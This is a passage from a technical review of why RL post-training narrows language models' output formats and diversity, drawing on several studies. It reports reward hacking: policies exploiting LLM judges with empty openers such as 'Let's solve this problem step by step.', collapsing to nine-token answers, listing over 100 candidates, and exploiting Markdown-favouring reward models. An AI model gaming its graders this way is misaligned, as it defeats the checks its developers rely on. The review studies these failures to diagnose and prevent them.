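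r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β = constant

and therefore

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that this optimum is unique and gives a nonzero probability to every response the reference model can produce.

In the first example, with the starting policy as the reference model, templates A and B earn the same reward, so the exponential multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and the odds of A over B stay at 1.5. When β is small, the wrong answer has almost no probability, leaving 60% for A and 40% for B. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves more generally that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model's distribution of correct answers.

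A template's share at the optimum is thus its share of the reference model's correct answers. In the earlier example, switching entirely to functions raised accuracy from 29% to 50%. Correct functions made up 15% of the policy's answers at the start, and correct snippets made up 14%. The optimum is therefore 52% functions and 48% snippets, which is not a collapse.

The result changes when the reward differs between layouts. Suppose template B earns an extra 0.1, perhaps because a reward model slightly prefers its headings. The bonus multiplies B's odds by exp(0.1/β):

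| β | Multiplier on B's odds | B's share with the bonus | B's share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 64% | 40% |
| 0.04 | 12 | 89% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.99% | 40% |
| 0.001 | e¹⁰⁰ | practically 100% | 40% |

At β = 0.01, a bonus a tenth the size of the reward for a correct answer is enough to reduce A to about one in 15,000 answers, even though A started ahead. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the non-zero probabilities that a KL penalty prevents collapse. That is true only in the sense that A remains possible, because samples from the policy would almost never include it.

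GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings make a narrow policy the correct solution to the training problem. They give two reasons. First, reward differences have an exponential effect on the policy's probabilities. This can cause format collapse by turning a slight preference into a single template. Second, equally rewarded answers keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, and lowering β does not make rare answers more likely relative to common ones. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse because the policy stays concentrated if the reference model was. But this second effect only preserves an existing imbalance. A policy that used two equally rewarded templates 60% and 40% of the time before training would still do so at the optimum.

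### Missing the optimum

A policy may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which count as correct if the first and last match. The model sees only the previous token when it chooses the next, so it can't use the first token to choose the third. The safest strategy is to repeat one token. With β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, although the ideal distribution puts about half its probability on the six correct sequences whose middle token differs from the other two.

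Language models can condition on the whole response so far, so this limitation probably matters less for layout. If the first token determines the template, a model needs only the right probabilities at that token to keep a 60/40 split. Other regularities, such as matching the layout to each problem, may be harder to represent.

Even a policy that can represent the optimum may not reach it within a training run. Dymetman found that a more capable version of the toy model also collapsed when β was small, because the push towards correct answers moved it to a narrow solution first. Starting training from a solution found with a larger β greatly reduced the problem.

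The three-answer example behaves similarly. With β = 0.04, A's share peaks at about 70% after a few dozen updates and then returns towards 60%. With β = 0.001, it passes 90% and keeps rising for more than 1,000 updates before the penalty starts to pull it back. The optimum is the same in both cases. These update counts don't translate into real training steps, but the contrast fits Zhao and colleagues' PPO runs, in which a coefficient of 0.001 did little and 0.01 kept some variety.

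Replacing the reference model during training, as Guo and colleagues did every 400 steps, weakens this protection. If the policy has drifted from 60/40 to 90/10 when the reference is replaced, the new optimum is 90/10, and the penalty no longer pulls the policy back to its original mix.

The formula can help identify the cause of a collapse. In Zhao and colleagues' run that settled on snippets, the starting shares were about 62% snippets and 28% functions, and functions were more accurate. The optimum would therefore have given snippets at most about 62/(62 + 28), or 69%, unless the accuracy of the two formats varied greatly from question to question. The policy's snippet share rose far above that although both formats earned the same reward, so the optimization most likely caused this collapse. If the reward is higher for one layout, the objective itself could cause the collapse, and better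 optimization would then only reach it sooner.

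## Weak reward signals and narrowing before reinforcement learning

A policy can also narrow when its rewards give it almost nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues use this to explain template collapse, in which an agent's reasoning stops depending on the prompt. In their account, each update combines a task gradient from differences in reward with a regularization gradient from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus (a term that encourages the policy to stay uncertain). When all the rollouts for a prompt earn about the same reward, the task gradient shrinks but the regularization gradient does not.

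The task gradient for a prompt is the average of A × s over its rollouts, where A is the rollout's reward minus the prompt's average reward, and s is the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. The mean square of A is the variance of the reward, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖task gradient‖ ≤ √(reward variance) × √(mean of ‖s‖²)

With rewards of 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct rollouts. Suppose the second factor is 1 and the regularization gradient has a size of 0.1 for every prompt. The table shows the smallest share that regularization can have of the two sizes combined:

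| Correct rollouts | √(reward variance) | Minimum share of regularization |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.30 | 25% |
| 99% | 0.10 | 50% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The last row is a zero-signal group, where only the KL and entropy terms change the policy. Such groups become more common as training succeeds.

Wang and colleagues checked this by sorting training prompts into six equal groups by reward variance. The task gradient grew with the variance, while the regularization gradient was about the same in every group.

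Wang and colleagues then argue that regularization erases the differences between prompts because it treats every prompt alike. This step is weaker, because the KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model's responses to the same prompt, which normally depend on the prompt. They themselves prove that a policy close enough to its reference model keeps nearly the same mutual information between prompt and reasoning, although the bound is too loose to be useful for long texts.

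The entropy bonus is a more plausible cause. Mutual information is the total variety of reasoning minus the variety for a single prompt. If the bonus adds 10 nats of variety for each prompt but only 6 nats across all prompts, mutual information falls by 4 nats. However, in one of the paper's own comparisons, the mutual-information proxies dropped sharply in the unfiltered baseline but stayed stable in runs that used KL or entropy regularization as an intervention, which is evidence against this explanation.

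### Training on one quartile at a time

A more direct experiment used Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban. At each step, Wang and colleagues ranked the prompts by reward variance and updated the policy on only one quarter of them. They did this in four separate runs, one for each quarter:

| Prompts used | Reported reward variance | Success | Mutual-information proxy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
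| Second | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The proxy fell steadily from the top quarter to the bottom, but success was slightly higher in the lowest quarter than in the third, although the paper describes both as falling steadily. The reversal is probably unimportant, since the reward variance in both quarters was close to zero. In effect, the experiment compares prompts whose rewards varied with prompts whose rewards barely varied, and the first kind gave about twice the success rate.

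This is good evidence that reward variance matters, but weaker evidence about why. Any method that learns from differences in reward should learn little when there are none. All four runs used the same regularization, so they can't show whether the KL and entropy terms caused the lower mutual information. Repeating the lowest-quarter run without those terms would test that.

### Keeping the prompts with varied rewards

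The proposed remedy is to filter prompts by reward variance. After sampling, the filter ranks prompts from highest to lowest variance and keeps the fewest top-ranked prompts that together account for a chosen share of the total variance, usually 90%. Suppose eight prompts have variances of 6, 3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The first two add up to 9 out of 10, so the filter discards the other six. A rule that always kept half the prompts would also have kept the third and fourth, which have very little signal.

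Wang and colleagues tested the filter on Sokoban; FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole; MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics questions; and Countdown, the number game. The table shows the change in peak success, in percentage points:

| Method and model | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Qwen2.5-3B | +16.0 | +10.9 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +6.9 |
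| DAPO, Qwen2.5-3B | +5.1 | +2.1 | +2.8 | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B | +9.0 | −3.0 | +1.2 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Dr. GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B | −0.4 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| PPO, Qwen2.5-0.5B | +22.9 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.7 | +5.5 |
| PPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B | +6.2 | +1.6 | +7.0 | +1.6 | +4.1 |
| PPO, Qwen2.5-7B | +4.9 | −0.6 | +11.7 | +0.3 | +4.1 |
| PPO, Llama3.2-3B | +18.8 | −0.2 | +3.7 | −1.2 | +5.3 |

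(The paper gives the GRPO average as +3.7, but its four results average +2.4.)

The average improved in every row, with no clear trend by model size. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 points on Sokoban. The largest gains came from a model that also takes images. Its score on FrozenLake with image input rose from 19.5% to 79%. DAPO probably gained less than PPO because it already discards groups in which every rollout earns the same reward.

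On Sokoban, the filter clearly helped Qwen2.5-3B under PPO, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Success rose from 12.9% to 28.9% in one comparison and from 15.6% to 23.6% in another. Both baselines used eight prompts per step with 16 rollouts each. Using 128 prompts with one rollout each, and no filter, also reached 23.6%. A team could therefore get much of the benefit by spreading its rollouts over more prompts, at least with PPO, which doesn't need a group of rollouts per prompt to estimate the advantage. The filter also cut the time per step by 26–41%, because fewer rollouts entered the update.

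One result is hard to reconcile with the theory. In a separate set of Sokoban runs, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance led to 44% success, training on the half with the lowest variance led to 29%, and training on all the prompts led to 17%. If low-variance prompts harm training, using them alone should have been worse than using all the prompts.

The filter lowered success on FrozenLake under GRPO by 3 points in the main comparison and by 5 in another configuration. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reward variances that were too similar across prompts to separate useful prompts from useless ones. They suggest checking the ratio of the standard deviation of these variances to their mean, which can be calculated from a single batch. The ratio was 0.33 in the failed FrozenLake run, and 1.16 and 1.29 in two Sokoban runs where the filter helped.

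Random environments cause a different problem, because luck also makes rewards vary. When the researchers made FrozenLake's ice more slippery, the filter kept a clear advantage up to 50% randomness but lost it at 80–100%. They also warn that aggressive filtering could reduce exploration, that the share to keep needs tuning for each task, and that a capable model might learn to inflate its reward variance. All their experiments involved single agents.

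The filter might also worsen format collapse. On a prompt that the policy always solves, only the KL penalty pulls its mix of layouts back towards the reference model's, and discarding the prompt removes that pull. None of the filtering experiments counted layouts, so this is untested.

### Runs without KL or entropy terms

As stated, the account can't explain collapse in runs with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, because a zero-signal group then produces no update. But Zhao and colleagues' policy settled on one format just as readily when they removed the KL penalty.

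Wang and colleagues prove that when updates consist only of random noise, the expected squared distance between the parameters and their starting point grows in proportion to the number of updates. So weak signals can still move a policy a long way, but in no preferred direction. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the policy would end up with generic reasoning or a single layout.

GRPO is another possible route, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This cancels the reward variance in the bound above, so a group with little variance no longer gets a weak update, and a single unlucky rollout can have a large effect. If 15 of 16 rollouts are right, each correct one has an advantage of +0.26 and the wrong one has −3.87, compared with +1 and −1 for an even split.

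Wang and colleagues prove that this division amplifies noise when reward variance is low. Their proof requires some randomness in the reward, as on FrozenLake, where the same moves can succeed once and fail the next time. A program that checks mathematics answers always gives the same response the same score, so the proof puts no lower limit on the noise. For such tasks, the feedback that favours whichever template is already common explains format collapse better, because it requires neither regularization nor a noisy reward.

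### Variety lost before reinforcement learning begins

Reinforcement learning can also start from a policy that has already narrowed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* traced this in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training. The study compared 13 models with 7 billion parameters, including their shared base model and three lines of training that start from it:

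- Think: supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by preference training and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct: further supervised fine-tuning of the Think model from its first stage, on about 2.2 million examples from a broader range of sources and without reasoning traces, followed by the same two later stages.
- RL-Zero: reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, with separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and general tasks.

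The preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning used a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty.

The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics and code to summaries, stories and contested questions. They removed any reasoning that came before the final answer. Their main measure, semantic diversity, was the average distance between the answers' embeddings. As a percentage of the base model's diversity, the average changes were:

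| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss in the Think and Instruct lines came before reinforcement learning. The Instruct model's supervised stage restored some variety, because it started from a Think model that had already lost 62%. This suggests that training on broader data can partly reverse the loss. DPO then removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had less left to lose.

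The small changes under reinforcement learning don't show that it is harmless, because little variety remained in either line by that stage. On grade-school mathematics, the Instruct model still had 82% of the base model's diversity before reinforcement learning, which then removed 37 percentage points. The Think model had only 30% left and lost almost nothing.

Most of the RL-Zero models improved very little, which weakens the stronger evidence they seem to offer that reinforcement learning preserves variety. They got between 50% and 61% of the grade-school problems right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. They may have stayed varied partly because training had changed them so little. One version with longer training on code improved greatly, solving about 66% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with at most 18% for the base model. Its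 answers overall were slightly more varied than the base model's, but its correct answers were less varied (0.071 against 0.123).

The type of reward also seemed to matter. On average, the version trained on instruction following kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and the first version trained on code kept 88%. The study suggests that a pass-or-fail test of a program allows fewer alternatives.

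It also recommends fine-tuning on text from more than two teacher models, but doesn't test this directly. Think and Instruct differed in their sources, their use of reasoning traces and their starting points, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

### Different words, similar answers

The wording of answers often became more varied while their meaning became less varied. On story prompts, the Think model's lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 over its full training, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Lexical diversity rose on 10 of the 15 tasks and fell on the other five, which were mostly mathematics and code. A team that measured only wording would often have concluded that training had made the answers more diverse.

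The reinforcement learning stage of the Think line showed the opposite pattern. Semantic diversity rose slightly on most tasks, while lexical diversity fell on nearly all of them. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* takes this as a sign that reinforcement learning made the surface of the answers more uniform while slightly broadening their content. The result is compatible with format collapse, but more uniform wording doesn't necessarily mean fewer layouts.

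### Answering without a chain of thought

The Think models normally write a chain of thought before answering. To test whether this narrows their answers, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section so that the models would answer immediately. Accuracy fell from 77% to 49% on algebra and from 88% to 56% on HumanEval, but the answers to mathematics and programming tasks did not become more varied.

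*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* concludes that removing the chain of thought recovered no diversity on any task, but its own results for summaries show a partial recovery:

| Source of the texts | Diversity, base | Diversity, Think | Diversity, Think without reasoning | Win rate, Think with and without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% → 13% |
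| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% → 50% |
| XSum news articles | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% → 74% |

The win rate is how often a language model preferred the summary to a reference summary. Quality fell on all three datasets, so some of the recovered variety may be variety among bad summaries. Still, the results don't support the claim that the narrowing is entirely fixed in the weights, regardless of the response's format. The claim holds up better for mathematics and code, but only for final answers. The study did not measure whether the reasoning had become more uniform.

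### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of correct answer

Answers can become more alike simply because the model stops making mistakes. To separate this from narrowing among correct answers, the study measured diversity across all 16 responses and across only the correct ones. On grade-school mathematics, the base model scored 0.172 on all responses and 0.135 on correct ones. The final Think model scored 0.051 and 0.050. Diversity fell by 0.121 overall and by 0.085 among correct answers, so about 70% of the loss remains when incorrect answers are excluded.

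The study's own estimates of the remaining share are somewhat lower for mathematics and vary widely between tasks:

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Programming, MBPP | 38% |
| Programming, HumanEval | Under 10% |

The split is approximate because it needs at least two correct answers per prompt. A better model meets that condition on more prompts, including harder ones, so the figures before and after training may not cover the same prompts.

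For code, the researchers also measured structural variety by comparing the syntax trees of correct programs, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). From the base model to the final Think model, the average distance fell from 0.93 to 0.59 on the MBPP programming problems, but only from 0.59 to 0.53 on those in HumanEval.

Lower variety among correct answers can make repeated sampling less useful. On algebra, the Think model without its chain of thought and the RL-Zero mathematics model were both right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

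### Chat templates

The way software presents the prompt can also narrow a model's answers. Chat software wraps each message in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Developers call this a chat template, although it is part of the input rather than a layout for the response.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same nine tasks with and without a chat template. The tasks included answering questions, completing stories, and suggesting news items, travel destinations and books. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For example, removing the template raised the average embedding distance between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's completions of short everyday stories from 0.18 to 0.37. The effect persisted at high sampling temperatures and in larger models.

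Yun and colleagues removed the template in stages to find out which part reduced variety. Replacing the official markers with meaningless ones of the same shape restored only a little variety. Plain labels for the user and assistant restored more, and the instruction alone produced the most. The models therefore seem to respond to the general shape of a chat, not only to the exact markers they saw in training.

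The chat template also affected the form of the answers. News items written from a bare instruction varied more in number of sentences, length and share of content words than those written with the template. With the template, token entropy was lower early in the response, where many layout decisions occur. These measures are closer to layout than embeddings are, but they don't show how many layouts the models used.

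Some of the extra variety may be of little use. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open models short openings with no topic, such as "Let's break this down." With a chat template, the models often replied with a brief question about what the user wanted. Without one, they wrote about everything from algebra to religion, but between 1.9% and 10.3% of outputs, depending on the model family, ended in endless repetition. For a chat user, a clarifying question is probably more useful than an essay on a random subject.

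These experiments changed the prompt but not the weights, so the models still had some of the variety that seemed to be missing from their chat responses. A team that samples a base model with bare prompts and the trained model with a chat template may therefore attribute to training a difference that partly comes from the prompt.

### Requests for JSON and XML

Asking for a particular output format can change the content of an answer, even when the format is irrelevant to the question. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) used 31 simple prompts, such as "Name a tree", and asked for the answer either as one word or in a data format such as JSON. The main measure was surprisal, which is how unlikely a model's answer is, in bits, given the other models' answers. Lower surprisal means a model gives the same answers as the others more often.

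| Requested format | Average change in surprisal |
|---|---|
| XML | −0.23 |
| JSON | −0.22 |
| YAML | −0.09 (not significant) |
| CSV | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Square brackets | +0.13 |

When Parikh asked the models to pick any word, "serendipity" made up 41% of the plain answers and 64% of the JSON answers. The number of different words across all models fell from 52 in plain answers to 36 in JSON. The format could also change which answer a model preferred. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in ordinary chat, but did so every time in JSON.

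These results mostly concern agreement between models. Under JSON, the average model repeated itself only slightly more, as the share of distinct answers among its four attempts fell from 0.42 to 0.39. The changes were also uneven. Only six of the 44 models individually showed a statistically significant change, though all six became more conventional.

In the 36 models that supported it, enforcing valid JSON lowered surprisal by only 0.03 bits more than asking for it alone. The effect therefore comes mainly from how the models respond to the request, not from restrictions on which tokens they can produce.

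Parikh attributes most of the effect to training in tool use, where models learn to answer in JSON or XML so that other software can read the output. Models see plenty of YAML and CSV but seldom have to answer in them, which would explain why those formats have a weaker effect. However, when the models could pick any word, all four data formats made "serendipity" more common, including YAML at 65% and CSV at 52%. Some of the association between data formats and conventional answers may therefore come from pretraining text. Parikh tested finished models with one wording per format, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

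If models do learn habits of content along with a format, a policy that converges on one format during reinforcement learning could also lose variety of content, even if the reward never favoured particular content. Nobody has yet tested this. A first step would be to run Parikh's prompts on the published Olmo 3 checkpoints, which would show whether the JSON effect is already present in the base model or appears later in training.

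## Reward exploitation or lost range

When training leaves a policy with one template, there are three readings of what happened:

- Exploitation: the template raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.
- Useful selection: the template leads to better answers, and training was right to favour it.
- Lost range: the policy can no longer answer well in other templates, or almost never does so by default.

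Lost range can accompany either exploitation or useful selection, because those explain why the template became dominant, while lost range concerns what the policy can still do. A template can also improve answers on some prompts and only raise the reward on others. Some collapses fit neither explanation. In the *Echo Chamber* run that settled on snippets, for example, the reward was accurate, but snippets were the less accurate format.

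A team needs to know which explanation applies because the responses differ. If the model is exploiting the reward, the reward should change. If it has selected a useful format, the team may not need to do anything. If it has lost its range, even a perfect reward may not bring the other templates back.

### Rewards for layout alone

Some rewards pay for layout openly. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models on mathematics with GRPO and gave a reward of 1 whenever a program recognised the answer as well-formed mathematics, whether or not it was right. For about 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as fast as it did with a reward for correct answers. After that it barely improved, even over 100 steps. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests:

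| Model | Before | Correctness reward | Format reward | Share of the gain from format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 101% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 44% |

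Scores rose on tests that were not part of the reward, so "exploitation" seems the wrong word for this. But part of the gain probably comes from presenting answers in a form the scoring program can read. Xin and colleagues think training brought out knowledge the models already had.

A format reward causes more trouble when the policy can earn it without reasoning through the task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), for example, describes a Qwen3 model trained to pick the better of two research ideas, with rewards for the right label and the required format. Near step 24,000, its outputs suddenly grew very long and its rewards fell sharply. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the format and the label, and the rewards recovered.

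The paper calls this reward hacking, but the rewards returned to roughly their earlier level, so the model presumably chose the better idea about as often without reasoning as with it. Dropping the reasoning is exploitation if the developers wanted it, but an efficient solution if they only wanted the label.

Long lists are a clearer case of reward exploitation. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that sometimes listed more than 100 possible answers after training with rewards for list answers. A longer list is more likely to include the right answer, but a list of 100 is of little use to a doctor.

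### Reward models that favour formatting

Reward models can favour a layout without anyone intending it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tested six reward models of 8 billion parameters on a benchmark that pairs right and wrong answers in different styles. These are the averages of their results:

| Formatting of the pair | How often the reward model preferred the right answer |
|---|---|
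| The right answer has the better formatting | 88% |
| Both have the same formatting | 74% |
| The wrong answer has the better formatting | 46% |

The worst of the six models was right only 34% of the time in the bottom row, so it usually scored a wrong answer in Markdown above a right one in plain text. A policy trained on such a model could earn more reward by adding headings than by checking its facts. When Sun and colleagues suppressed ten internal features that responded to Markdown, the bottom-row average rose to 54%, but the top-row average fell to 83% because formatting had been helping the models in that row.

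People also like formatting, which complicates the diagnosis. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared responses to the same prompt, adjusting for which model wrote them, and found that ratings were 5.56 points higher per standard deviation of length and 1.93 points higher per standard deviation of lists and headings. These are associations, and longer answers may contain more useful content. Still, a reward model that gives a small bonus for lists may be predicting ratings correctly. The bonus becomes a problem when it outweighs correctness, or when a weak KL penalty lets the policy turn a slight preference into a single template.

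The direction of a bias is hard to predict. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured long answers, whereas state-of-the-art models can overcorrect and penalize length. A team therefore has to test the reward model it uses.

How quickly a policy exploits a bias seems to depend on how easily it can produce the favoured feature. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied rewards with biases towards certain words, tones, self-praise or a format. Once exploitation began, the shortcut became at least 40% more common within 100 steps in every run except one with a format bias. Qwen3-4B produced that format in only 66% of 300 attempts, much less often than the other features. Most models can easily produce headings and bullet points, so the difficulty of producing a format offers little protection against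 exploitation of the most familiar layouts.

### Judges that accept an opening line

The most extreme exploitation involves language models that grade answers against a reference solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of stock openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct.

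They then gave ten nearly empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges. On questions from many subjects, the judges accepted them at these rates:

| Judge | Average over the ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
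| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge with extra training | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Qwen2.5-72B judge, the response "Let's solve this problem step by step." earned the reward 70.5% of the time. A policy that could solve only half the questions would therefore earn more reward by giving this response than by attempting them. Reinforcing it is clearly not useful selection, since it contains no answer.

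For the extra training, Zhao, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting judge agreed with human graders about as well as the best of the others. A 32-billion-parameter version still accepted up to 5% of the empty responses on another dataset. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The test takes little enough compute to run on any judge before training.

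### Rewards for the model's own confidence

A team that has no tests or reference answers can reward a policy for being confident. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried four such rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 6,753 programming problems. All four rewards are higher when the policy concentrates its probability on fewer tokens.

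With rewards based on the model's confidence, average response length fell from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. With GRPO and real program tests, it was still about 5,300. Accuracy improved early on, but with one of the confidence rewards, self-certainty, it had fallen to 9.3% by step 200, compared with 15.4% for GRPO at step 100. The policy had become more confident in both correct and incorrect programs. This counts as exploitation because confidence was supposed to stand in for correctness. However, the study measured response length and not templates.

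A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 slowed the shortening but did not prevent it. With self-certainty, responses had shrunk to about 1,460 tokens by step 80, when accuracy was 13.0%. Jin and colleagues compare this accuracy with 9.3% without the penalty, but that figure comes from step 200, so the penalty probably helped less than the comparison suggests.

Collapse didn't always produce short answers. In the study's comparison of group sizes, the other three rewards drove policies trained with 16 rollouts per prompt towards the 8,192-token limit, with almost no entropy left. With the penalty added, those runs produced responses of 1,000 to 1,200 tokens.

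Jin and colleagues also tested how much of the damage was reversible by switching from each confidence reward to GRPO with real tests and training for another 40 steps. A model trained with GRPO from the start reached 15.4%.

| Reward before the switch | Accuracy after switching at step 50 | Accuracy after switching at step 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Low token entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% |
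| Wide gap between the two likeliest tokens | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| High probability of the chosen tokens | 14.3% | 13.9%, then down to 12.9% |

The study concludes that GRPO can't recover from late checkpoints. The runs in the top and bottom rows fit that conclusion, but those in the middle two recovered almost completely, even though their policies had also collapsed to very low entropy. Exploitation therefore led to lasting damage in only some runs, and entropy at the time of the switch would not have reliably distinguished them from the runs that recovered.

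Qwen3-4B was an exception to the general failure. On the main programming test, it scored 41.5% with self-certainty and 34.6% with GRPO. Confidence can be a useful signal for a model whose confident answers are usually right.

### OpenAI's goblins

A rewarded style can also spread to prompts where it was never rewarded. The best-documented example concerns vocabulary. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

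In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the company to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found it concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions were to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a per-response rate about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

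The Nerdy prompt explained some of this, since it asked for playful language. To check whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

That still didn't explain the goblins in ordinary conversations. OpenAI tracked both words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and their use increased by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. The reward had applied only with the prompt, so the habit had apparently transferred. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop: outputs with the habit end up in the supervised fine-tuning data and make the next model more prone to it. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions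 of goblins and gremlins. The habit also included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

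The score comparison is good evidence that the reward favoured the words, and the parallel increases are good evidence of transfer. OpenAI does not report a training run that changed only the reward, so readers can't separate the reward's effect from that of the recycled data. The case is about words, but a layout could spread in the same way. For example, a reward for tidy headings in business reports might lead a model to put headings in letters of condolence.

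### Matching the method to the problem

Useful selection can look like collapse in the measurements. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B an artificial arithmetic with symbols in place of numbers. Some problems gave a starting value and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting value. The model could reason forwards from the start or backwards from the end, and each method suited one kind of problem.

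Three versions of the model learned from 2,048 worked examples that used forward reasoning only, backward reasoning only, or an even mixture of both. All three began at about 80% accuracy on short problems. Unlike the other two, the mixed model made mistakes because it chose a method at random and picked the wrong one half the time.

The models then diverged under GRPO on longer problems. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the mixed model reached at least 95% on both kinds of problem in all three runs. The reward depended only on the final answer, but the mixed model had learned to reason forwards on one kind and backwards on the other. Most of the improvement came from choosing the right method, and a smaller part from using it better.

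The trained model varied little on any single problem but still used both methods overall, like an assistant that uses code for programming questions and numbered lists for recipes.

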